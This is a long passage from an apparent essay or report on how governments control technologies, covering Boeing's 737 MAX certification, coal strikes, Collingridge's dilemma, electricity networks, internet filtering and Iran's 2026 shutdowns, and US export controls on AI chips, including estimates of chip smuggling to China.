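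The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify that the design was safe, but American law lets it delegate much of the checking. The agency authorised a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees to act on its behalf, overseen by a few dozen of its own staff. For the MAX, it delegated most of the certification plans and eventually the approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The employees doing this work had a duty to the FAA while being paid by Boeing.

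The FAA had reasons to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines had also built an excellent safety record under the same system. In Ashby's terms, delegation increased the FAA's variety, but only to the extent that the people regulating on its behalf shared its aims.

In October 2019 a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Information about the software had reached different FAA groups in fragments. During development, Boeing had also increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to up to 2.5 degrees. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had been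 deceptive about this change with the FAA group that set pilot training. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury later acquitted the one pilot whom prosecutors charged.

In its final report in September 2020, the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Besides the deception, Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within seconds, which suggests that Wallach was right to doubt that firms fully understand the consequences of what they do. Information was not always enough to prevent harm, either. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while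 Boeing worked on one.

A test like West Virginia's would probably have missed the MCAS fault. Volkswagen's cars polluted on almost every journey, whereas MCAS became deadly only when a sensor failed, so an outsider could have flown a MAX for months and recorded nothing unusual. Finding the fault took someone who knew how the software worked and thought to feed it a false reading. Independent measurement is a strong check on harms that appear in everyday use, but it is weak against rare failures unless the regulator can trigger them in a simulator.

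### Coal miners and the power to interrupt

Workers can use a technology's vulnerable points against both firms and governments. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal gave them an unusual opportunity to do this. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on huge quantities of coal, which travelled from a few coalfields along a few railways and through a few ports. Miners dug it underground, largely out of their managers' sight. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could halt an economy by striking together. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. Mitchell thinks this power helped workers win the vote, recognition for their unions, and social insurance.

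Oil gave workers fewer such opportunities. It needed fewer workers for the same energy, and most of them worked above ground under supervision. Pumps and pipelines did much of what miners and railwaymen had done, and a tanker could sail to another port if dockers at the first one went on strike. More than a tenth of the money from the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, went on oil. Mitchell argues that this spending was partly meant to weaken the coal unions. In effect, governments and companies reduced the workers' control by making substitution easier.

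British miners' leverage over the government depended heavily on whether it had substitutes for newly mined coal. In 1972 striking miners stopped coal from reaching power stations, which led to power cuts, and the government gave them most of what they wanted. Before the strike of 1984–5 the government built up large stocks of coal, and it burned more oil during the strike. The miners stayed out for almost a year and lost.

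Mitchell's account is better at explaining when workers could hurt an economy than at explaining democracy, since Germany and Russia also had large coalfields but took very different political paths. Oil did not end workers' power, and strikes by Iranian oil workers helped bring down the Shah in 1979. Oil also gave new power to the governments of oil-producing countries, as Arab states showed when they cut production and imposed an embargo in 1973. A government that relies on a chokepoint therefore has to consider that others, such as workers or foreign states, could close it.

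### Records and whistleblowers

Complexity also creates evidence against the firms that exploit it. A large engineering project needs test results, emails, minutes and invoices, and hundreds of people see some of them. This gives governments another means of control, since they can demand the documents and protect or pay people who come forward. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages of records on the 737 MAX. In a 2015 email among them, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

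The formula for the chance of controlling at least one input also gives the chance that at least one person reveals a secret. Suppose 30 people know of a fraud, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. The chance that at least one does so within nine years is 1 − 0.99²⁷⁰, or about 93 per cent. Volkswagen nevertheless kept its fraud secret for roughly nine years after designing the software in 2006. Colleagues do not decide independently, because they share bosses, loyalties and a fear of losing their jobs. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who checked designs for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

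Records have a similar weakness. They help investigators who already know what to look for, but they seldom reveal wrongdoing on their own, and people can destroy them. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted in its guilty plea, about 40 employees of the company and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents as investigators closed in. The same statement describes an employee who told California's regulators about the software in August 2015, against instructions from management. By then the road tests had made the secret much harder to keep, so the employee risked less by talking than a colleague would have in 2008.

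Governments can change that calculation earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In December 2020 Congress extended legal protection for aviation whistleblowers to employees of aircraft manufacturers. Such laws help most when somebody inside the firm understands the danger, so they would have helped less with the parts of the MCAS failure that Boeing's engineers had themselves misjudged.

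## What happens to control as a technical system grows: power grids and the internet

Correcting Volkswagen's exhaust software would have cost far less in 2006, before any customer's car ran it, than in 2015, when millions of cars did. But in 2006 no regulator knew it needed correcting. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that governments face this problem with technologies in general. Early on, they can change a technology cheaply but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

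### Keeping decisions reversible

One of Collingridge's examples was lead in petrol. Lead keeps fuel from igniting too early, so car makers could build engines that compressed the fuel harder, and refineries planned their output around the additive. Removing the lead then meant changing engines, refineries and filling stations together. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Governments eventually removed it, but Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021, a hundred years after American engineers discovered the additive's effect.

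Leaded petrol fits the second half of Collingridge's dilemma better than the first. American public-health experts warned about it in the 1920s, before most of the world's engines depended on it. Collingridge knew that a few experts can dominate a field. Genus and Stirling mention his "Kehoe problem", named after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings led regulators to adopt the wrong safety limit. Governments sometimes miss early knowledge that others already have because they listen to the wrong people.

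Collingridge listed four features that make a technology inflexible: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. If a power station takes ten years to build, its owner learns about mistakes ten years late, after spending most of the money. These features are different from having many parts, so a concrete dam can be simpler than most phone apps but much harder to undo.

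His remedy was to keep decisions reversible. He defined the *control cost* of a decision as the cost of correcting it if it turns out to be wrong. When nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because they lose less money if they fail. He also favoured many small units over a few large ones, and several competing technologies over one.

Flexibility usually means giving up economies of scale. Suppose a company expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity. One large station costs 100 units of currency, while ten small ones cost 12 each, or 120 in all. If demand turns out to be half the forecast, a company building the small stations one at a time can stop after five and spend 60, but the large station still costs 100. If the probability of that is p, the small stations cost 60p + 120(1 − p) on average, which is less than 100 when p is above one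 third. The advantage disappears if the company has to order all ten before it knows whether demand will fall short.

Collingridge thought electricity planners rarely saw such errors because of what he called the hedging circle. Planners feared shortages more than surpluses, so they forecast high demand and built plenty of capacity. Customers then used more electricity because it was plentiful, which made the forecast look right.

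Genus and Stirling think Collingridge is weaker on politics. He wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but didn't explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against a much more powerful company or ministry. Even if a government adopts a policy of keeping options open, everyone with influence may still prefer the large station.

### How electricity networks gathered momentum

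In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes gave a fuller account of how a technology becomes hard to change, comparing the growth of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain between 1880 and 1930. Each network was a large technical system, in which machines, firms, rules and users depend on one another to work. Hughes thought people could shape such a system fairly freely while it was young. As it grew, it acquired what he called momentum, as a growing mass of equipment, trained staff, investors and customers kept it going in roughly the same direction.

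Much of the growth came from the economics of the power station. A company had to build enough capacity for the evening, when people switched on their lamps, and most of it stood idle during the day. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, therefore sold cheap daytime power to trams and factories. If a station that can supply 100 megawatts supplies 25 on average, each unit of electricity bears four times as much of the building cost as it would at full output. Raising the average to 50 megawatts halves the building cost per unit. Lower costs let companies cut prices and attract more customers, whose payments funded larger stations.

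Politics still made a great difference in the early years. London's many local authorities each wanted their own supply, and shortly before the First World War the London area had 65 electricity undertakings using ten different frequencies, while Chicago had one dominant company. Some early choices have lasted. In the 1890s Tokyo bought German generators that ran at 50 cycles a second, and Osaka bought American ones that ran at 60. Japan's grid has been split between the two frequencies ever since. When the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 knocked out power stations in the east, the west could send only about one gigawatt across the divide, and the Tokyo area had rolling blackouts.

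Growth also gave governments new powers over electricity. In 1898 Insull called for state regulation of prices, expecting it to protect companies like his from competitors and city politicians. American states began setting up commissions in 1907, which could supervise one monopoly much more easily than dozens of small firms. By 1932, eight holding companies controlled almost three-quarters of the investor-owned industry. Congress passed a law against such large holding companies in 1935, and the number of registered holding companies fell from 216 in 1938 to 18 in 1958. The government changed who owned the system without the far greater expense of replacing the wires or interrupting service.

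Hughes thought people could redirect a system even after it had gained momentum, by putting pressure on many of its components at once. His example was American car makers in the 1970s, which turned to smaller and cleaner cars under the combined pressure of oil prices, environmental rules and public opinion. This is hard to do, as it is with other kinds of steering, because several pressures have to act together.

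Gregory Unruh applied a similar idea to climate policy in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000). He argued that fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them had developed together. Roads encourage people to buy cars, drivers vote for more roads, and engineering schools train people for existing industries. A cleaner technology can therefore fail to spread even when it would be cheaper overall.

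Researchers have tried to measure part of this lock-in by adding up the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will emit before it wears out. *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5C target* (2019) puts the total at about 658 billion tonnes, more than half of it from electricity. The estimate ranges from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes depending on assumptions about how long and how hard the equipment runs. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) estimates that the world can emit only another 170 billion tonnes, about four years of emissions at current rates, and still limit warming to 1.5°C. The two estimates have different starting dates, since the first uses data from 2018, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters.

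"Committed" is slightly misleading, because owners can run a plant less or close it early. The world's coal-fired capacity grew by 3.5 per cent in 2025, while the electricity it generated fell by 0.6 per cent, according to IET, the British engineering institution. In China and India, new wind and solar power met almost all the growth in demand. The plants still carry debts and provide jobs, but they burn less coal than their builders planned.

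### Germany's nuclear closures

A government can end the use of an entrenched technology, as Germany did with nuclear power. Its reactors had all the features on Collingridge's list, and in 2010 they supplied about 22 per cent of the country's electricity. A centre-left government agreed with the reactors' owners in 2000 to phase them out. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Eight of the 17 reactors closed that year, and the last three closed in April 2023.

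In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated the cost of the first wave of reactor closures. They used hourly records from power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports made up most of the missing electricity. The estimated cost to society was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The government also agreed in 2021 to pay the reactors' owners about €2.4 billion in compensation, after the owners won in the constitutional court.

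The largest part of that estimate depends on how much society should pay to prevent a death. The estimate also covers years when Germany had less wind and solar power than it has now. Supporters of the closures would also give more weight to avoiding an accident and further nuclear waste. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the accident risk would have to be much greater than the evidence suggests to justify the closures. The policy was feasible, but it probably did public health more harm than good.

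Germany was able to close its nuclear reactors partly because four companies owned them and each reactor needed a licence that parliament could end. Coal, gas, wind and foreign power stations could also supply the same grid, and households noticed little on the day the last reactors closed. Germany removed one component of a large technical system and left the system in place. Coal has been harder to give up because whole regions depend on mining it. The 2020 law that ends coal power by 2038 came with up to €40 billion for those regions.

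### From a borderless network to one with gatekeepers

Power companies were large and visible almost from the start, but the early internet was not, and many of its users thought that no government could control it. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, in which he told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather."

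The lawyers David Johnson and David Post made a more careful case the same year in *Law and Borders*. They argued that laws apply within territories because a government has power over the people there, events there mostly affect those people, the people have in some sense consented to its rule, and travellers crossing a border know that the rules are about to change. A message on the internet can cross a dozen countries without its sender noticing. A government that tried to stop unwelcome messages at the border would have to examine an impossible number of them. Johnson and Post proposed treating cyberspace as a separate place, where users and network operators would mostly develop their own rules.

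Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, argued in *Internet Points of Control* (2003) that a government unable to reach a website abroad can still give orders to the internet providers that connect its own citizens. Pennsylvania, for example, passed a law in 2002 requiring providers to block sites with child pornography. The state did not have to find or prosecute the people running the sites, but providers often blocked an internet address that many sites shared. In 2004 a federal court struck the law down after hearing that the effort to block fewer than 400 sites had also cut off more than a million innocent ones.

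In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu extended the argument to search engines, payment companies and other intermediaries. Their best-known example is a French case against Yahoo, whose American site carried auctions of Nazi memorabilia that were illegal to sell in France. Yahoo said it could not tell which visitors were French. Three experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70 per cent of them from their internet addresses, and about 90 per cent if it also asked visitors where they were. In November 2000 the court ordered Yahoo to block French visitors from the auctions. Yahoo had a French subsidiary with assets the court could seize, and within two months it banned the items from its auctions altogether.

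Yahoo denied that the court had influenced the ban, but Americans still lost access to auctions that were legal in the United States. Johnson and Post had feared this kind of spillover, in which one country's control reaches people elsewhere who never voted for it.

Payment companies have also given governments a great deal of control. In 2005 American officials persuaded the major credit card companies to stop handling payments for online cigarette sellers, most of which were breaking tax or age laws. Ribisl and colleagues (2011) tracked hundreds of these sellers. The share accepting cards or PayPal fell from 99 per cent to 37 per cent, and traffic to the most popular sites fell by more than two-thirds. The ban did not close the market, because many sellers switched to personal cheques, but most customers evidently weren't willing to pay that way.

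Goldsmith and Wu thought such imperfect control was usually enough, because a government can achieve much of what it wants by making the forbidden thing inconvenient. The internet's growth made control easier. A few thousand enthusiasts could run their own servers and exchange files directly, but hundreds of millions of ordinary users wanted search, shops and payments that were easy to use. The companies that provided these became very large, because a search engine or payment network gets cheaper or more useful as more people use it. They also acquired offices, bank accounts and employees in the countries whose governments Barlow had told to leave the internet alone.

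### Napster and its successors

The design of a file-sharing system affects how easily it can be controlled. Napster, which appeared in 1999, let people copy music from one another's computers, but its own servers kept the index of who had which song. In early 2001 it had more than 20 million users. American courts ordered it to keep copyrighted songs off the service, but it could not do so reliably and shut down in July 2001. Users needed the index to find songs and only Napster supplied it, so the record companies needed to win only one case.

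Later programs had no central index. On Gnutella, a user's computer passed a search request to a few others, which passed it on. Kazaa and Grokster used a similar approach, with some users' computers acting as temporary local indexes. The record companies responded by suing more than 30,000 individuals in the United States between 2003 and 2008. They also sued the companies that distributed the software. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could be liable if it encouraged people to infringe copyright, and Grokster closed. LimeWire, the most popular program for using Gnutella, lasted until a court order in 2010. Although the software stayed on people's computers, closing a company stopped the updates and the advertising that brought in new users.

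BitTorrent, released in 2001, separated the functions further. The program moves the files, while independent websites help people find them. British courts ordered internet providers to block one of these sites, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, then 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher et al., 2020) compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had not. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services, because people moved to other pirate sites or got around the block. Blocking the 53 sites increased the use of paid legal services by 7 to 12 per cent, and blocking the 19 sites had a similar effect.

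Substitution probably explains the difference, since blocking dozens of sites at once made the remaining ones harder to find. The effect also depended on people having a legal alternative, and by 2013 subscription services offered most of what a casual pirate wanted. Decentralisation meant the record and film companies had to win more cases, but the law could still restrict file sharing because most people needed an easily found website to start from.

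### How often governments filter or shut down the internet

Some governments have gone much further than ordering a few blocks. China has blocked Google, Facebook, YouTube and many other foreign services for years. The blocks cause fairly little disruption because Chinese companies offer similar services that obey the government's rules on censorship and surveillance. Determined people can get round the filters, but most people do not try very hard. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave about a thousand students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet, and roughly half never used it. Temporary encouragement to read foreign news changed the students' habits more than access alone did.

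Internet filtering seems to work best when people do not miss what it removes. Suddenly blocking a service they already use can weaken a government's control over what they read. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users who had paid little attention to censorship obtained a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the sites a person visits from the local internet provider. Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that some went on to join other blocked services and read political material they had never looked for.

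A shutdown is cruder, because it cuts a region or country off altogether. In *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital-rights group Access Now, Rosson and Anthonio (2026) counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. These counts include blocks on individual platforms. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases. Governments and armed groups also cut off satellite internet 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024, as more people came to rely on it.

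These counts are uncertain. They total 906 shutdowns over three years, almost as many as the 916 that the Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* recorded over seven. The two groups use much the same definition, so they must differ in how they verify shutdowns or decide where one ends and another begins. Rosson and Anthonio also acknowledge that they miss some cases, so a rise of 3 per cent in a year could easily come from better monitoring.

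There is stronger evidence about how long shutdowns last. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) found that 71 per cent were over within a day and 95 per cent within 30 days. Among national shutdowns, 83 per cent lasted a day or less. Blocks on particular services lasted much longer, and half of those still in force had lasted more than 900 days. One would expect this pattern if the harm shutdowns cause limits how governments use them. Cutting off a whole country hurts everyone in it, including the government's supporters, whereas blocking one app hurts fewer people and gives local competitors a reason to welcome the block.

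A shutdown can last a day and still achieve nothing. Exam shutdowns, which several countries use to prevent cheating, rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024, then fell to 59 in 2025. The Internet Society doubts that they work, because pupils can cheat over an ordinary phone call with a hidden earpiece. Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) found that shutdowns in India tended to coincide with more violent protest, perhaps because peaceful marches need more coordination than riots. But Indian officials order shutdowns where they already expect trouble, so it is hard to know how much of the violence the shutdowns caused.

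### Iran in 2026

Iran's government is unusually well placed to cut the country off from the global internet. Nearly all international traffic passes through two organisations, a state telecoms company and a research institute that set up the country's first connection in the 1990s, and the government controls all the major operators, directly or indirectly. Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*, describe how the government's methods changed. In November 2019 it cut most people off for about six days. In September 2022 it shut down mobile networks at night but left fixed lines running, to limit the economic and political damage. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, it filtered traffic at the national gateway, and international traffic fell by about 90 per cent.

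On 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government stopped almost all internet traffic in a little over two hours. At first it also cut much of the domestic network, including some landlines. Rosson and Anthonio cite a count of 7,002 confirmed killings in the crackdown by 12 February, with many more cases under investigation. Traffic began to recover more fully on 27 January, but a second shutdown began on 28 February, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Cloudflare (2026), an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, saw traffic from Iran fall to well under 1 per cent of its previous level and stay there, with small exceptions, until 26 May.

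Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026) called Iran's internet blackout the longest in modern history, citing a monitoring group's count of 2,093 hours. The Internet Society lists an earlier national shutdown of 102 days, so the record depends on what counts as a shutdown. Either way, a government with two gateways and obedient operators kept about 90 million people almost completely offline for nearly three months.

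The shutdown was also very expensive. In April the communications minister put the losses at more than $35 million a day, or about $1.5 billion since the war began, according to Iran International (2026). At that rate, 88 days would cost about $3.1 billion. A representative of Iran's Chamber of Commerce gave a similar figure for direct losses and added $70 million to $80 million a day in indirect damage, RFE/RL reported. A deputy telecoms minister put the digital sector's direct losses at about $14.1 million a day, according to Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*. None of them published a method, and those who wanted the internet back had a reason to estimate high. War and inflation of more than 50 per cent also make it hard to say which losses came from the shutdown.

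Iran's government tried to keep control while reducing the economic damage. During the blackout it sold a service called "Internet Pro" to groups it considered economically important, such as technology companies and members of the Chamber of Commerce. They paid about $11 for 50 gigabytes, according to DW. People outside those groups did not get the service. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) describes women in small towns who had sold dried fruit, food and handmade clothes online and lost an income their families needed.

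Iran has also spent decades building a domestic network that could keep the economy running without the global internet. According to *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever*, this network has not so far prevented the economic damage of shutdowns, partly because the state needs a large technology industry for surveillance and for running a modern economy. During the unrest of 2022, the head of one mobile operator complained publicly that the restrictions were crippling the business. The companies the government relies on to control the internet therefore have their own reasons to resist that control.

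Access came back slowly. On 26 May traffic reached only 40 per cent of its 2026 peak, and ACLED's *Has Iran really restored internet access?* (2026) found in early June that connections were still very slow and many platforms restricted. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, Iran's first vice president was saying publicly by September that filtering weakened the state's control because it had driven so many people to VPNs. But lawmakers received a new bill to tighten censorship, as RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* reports.

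In the early 1990s, cutting Iran's only international connection would have inconvenienced some academics and given the government little power over anyone else. By 2026, so many people depended on the internet that closing the international gateways could isolate the whole population, but doing so also cost tens of millions of dollars a day. Growth can give a government more ways to control people through a network while making each one more expensive to use. Governments that want to limit the expense have looked for narrower measures, such as cutting mobile networks at night or issuing access permits to favoured businesses. These take more work than closing a gateway because officials must decide who needs access and for what. Each exemption also creates a connection that other people can borrow or buy.

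## The chip supply chain as a means of controlling AI

Iran's government could take the country offline because nearly all its international internet traffic passes through two organisations. The supply chain for the specialised chips used to train frontier AI models is just as concentrated, but the companies it depends on are private and based in several countries. A government that wants to control the supply therefore needs either legal power over foreign firms or the help of governments that have it.

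### From design software to data centres

In late 2026, all the firms that could do the hardest steps in making AI chips were in the United States or in places friendly to it.

| Stage | Capable firms | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three: Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
| Most advanced lithography machines | One: ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Three: TSMC, which makes nearly all AI chips, Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
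| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | A handful, led by TSMC | Mostly Taiwan |
| Data centres | Dozens of large operators | Many countries, but mostly the United States |

Companies such as Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon use design software to arrange billions of transistors and test the circuit before manufacture. A lithography machine then projects the pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

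Fabrication is almost as concentrated. Almost all AI chips come from one company in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older lithography machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked to feed the chip data quickly. Its makers depend on ASML too. SK Hynix plans to buy about $8 billion of EUV equipment by the end of 2027, according to Garg (2026), *SK Hynix invests in EUV as AI boom tightens conventional DRAM supply*. Packaging joins the memory to the processor. Today's leading chips rely on a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025.

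Restricting some inputs to AI chips would let a government target AI much more precisely than restricting others. Epoch AI calculated that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production. Limiting HBM would therefore affect AI almost exclusively, while limiting advanced fabrication in general would affect phones and laptops much more than AI.

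The number of firms involved grows quickly once the finished chips go to data centres. A government that wants to control EUV machines has to watch only one company, which sells a few dozen a year and sends engineers to maintain them. AI chips leave Taiwan by the million and pass through server makers, resellers and cloud companies. Governments can intervene at more points in these later stages, but each point gives them less control.

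### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 paper that measured the growth of training compute, calls compute detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

Computing power is detectable because the chips for training a frontier model fill buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. It is excludable because a chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. It is quantifiable because the amount of computation depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, an H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about three times the level at which the 2023 US executive order on AI required a company to notify the government.

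Data and algorithms mostly lack these properties. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program without taking it away from its owner, and engineers who change jobs take the ideas with them. Data and algorithms are also hard to count. A million pages of mathematics take up as much disk space as a million pages of advertising, but they don't train a model to do the same things.

Compute becomes less excludable when companies rent it out. A customer can train a model on chips in another country without possessing any, so border inspections can control where the chips are without controlling who uses them. This is now one of the main problems for American policy.

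### How the United States reaches foreign companies

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman proposed the concept of "weaponized interdependence" in 2019. Global networks for money, information and goods tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains by connecting to the hub that others already use. A state with legal power over a hub can cut rivals off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). The United States had done both with SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messages tell banks to move money. Farrell and Newman later described Washington as "a spider at the heart of a global web", a phrase quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 study of export controls.

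The United States controls chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses American equipment to make chips designed with American software, so the US government can forbid it to supply a Chinese customer.

The theory needs some modification for this supply chain because the United States has no company that can replace ASML. American power over ASML depends partly on the company's use of components made in the United States and partly on persuading the Dutch government. Japan also makes essential equipment. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, after months of negotiation.

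### American controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to send China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers a version of its A100 with slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection limit, and Nvidia designed the H20, which has far less processing power but very fast memory. Running a finished model depends heavily on fast memory, so the H20 was more useful than one would expect from its processing power. Like Volkswagen, Nvidia designed products around the regulator's measurements, but it did so openly and legally.

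The US government added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controls in December 2024. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April but reversed that decision in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip.

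In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the government 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Supporters say such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. IFP, an American think tank, replied that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet demand anyway, and that China would probably guarantee Huawei customers whatever American companies sold there.

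The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. It would now judge each one individually, provided the chip stayed below limits on both processing power and memory speed. The exporter also had to meet several conditions:

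- Shipments of a product to China could be no more than half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and could not delay American orders.
- The buyer had to screen the people using the chips remotely, and the exporter had to list remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- An independent laboratory had to test a sample of the chips in the United States before they left. It could have no financial interest in the deal and no Chinese owner.

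The laboratory test is a reliable check of a measurable quantity. The testers do not work for the company whose product they examine, unlike the Boeing employees who examined the 737 MAX. But a test in America shows only what the chip can do, and the bureau has to rely on the buyer's own screening to learn who uses it later.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reported that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. The number of chips a country gets under an export licence also depends on whether its own government wants its companies to buy them.

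The United States tightened its policy again on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Until then, a company based in Singapore, for example, could generally buy restricted chips and rent them to Chinese firms. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide if the supplier knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to consumers.

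"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for a good deal of research, but not for training a frontier model.

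The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American-owned companies, and makes it harder for factories to treat a customer's advanced chip as uncontrolled. It formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model weights.

The administration was divided over it. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported disagreements over chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau was issuing it.

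Companies reacted quickly. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for related data centres. The paper adds that a gap remains because Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. In early December, Congress was considering further bills, and a Senate committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips reaching China.

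### How many restricted chips reach China

Leakage is the share of a controlled good or capability that reaches those the controls are meant to exclude. Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from known cases.

The most detailed attempt to estimate chip smuggling, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), made two estimates of the total through the end of 2025. Both are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by each one's likely sales, and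 gave about 700,000. Combining the two produced a median of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

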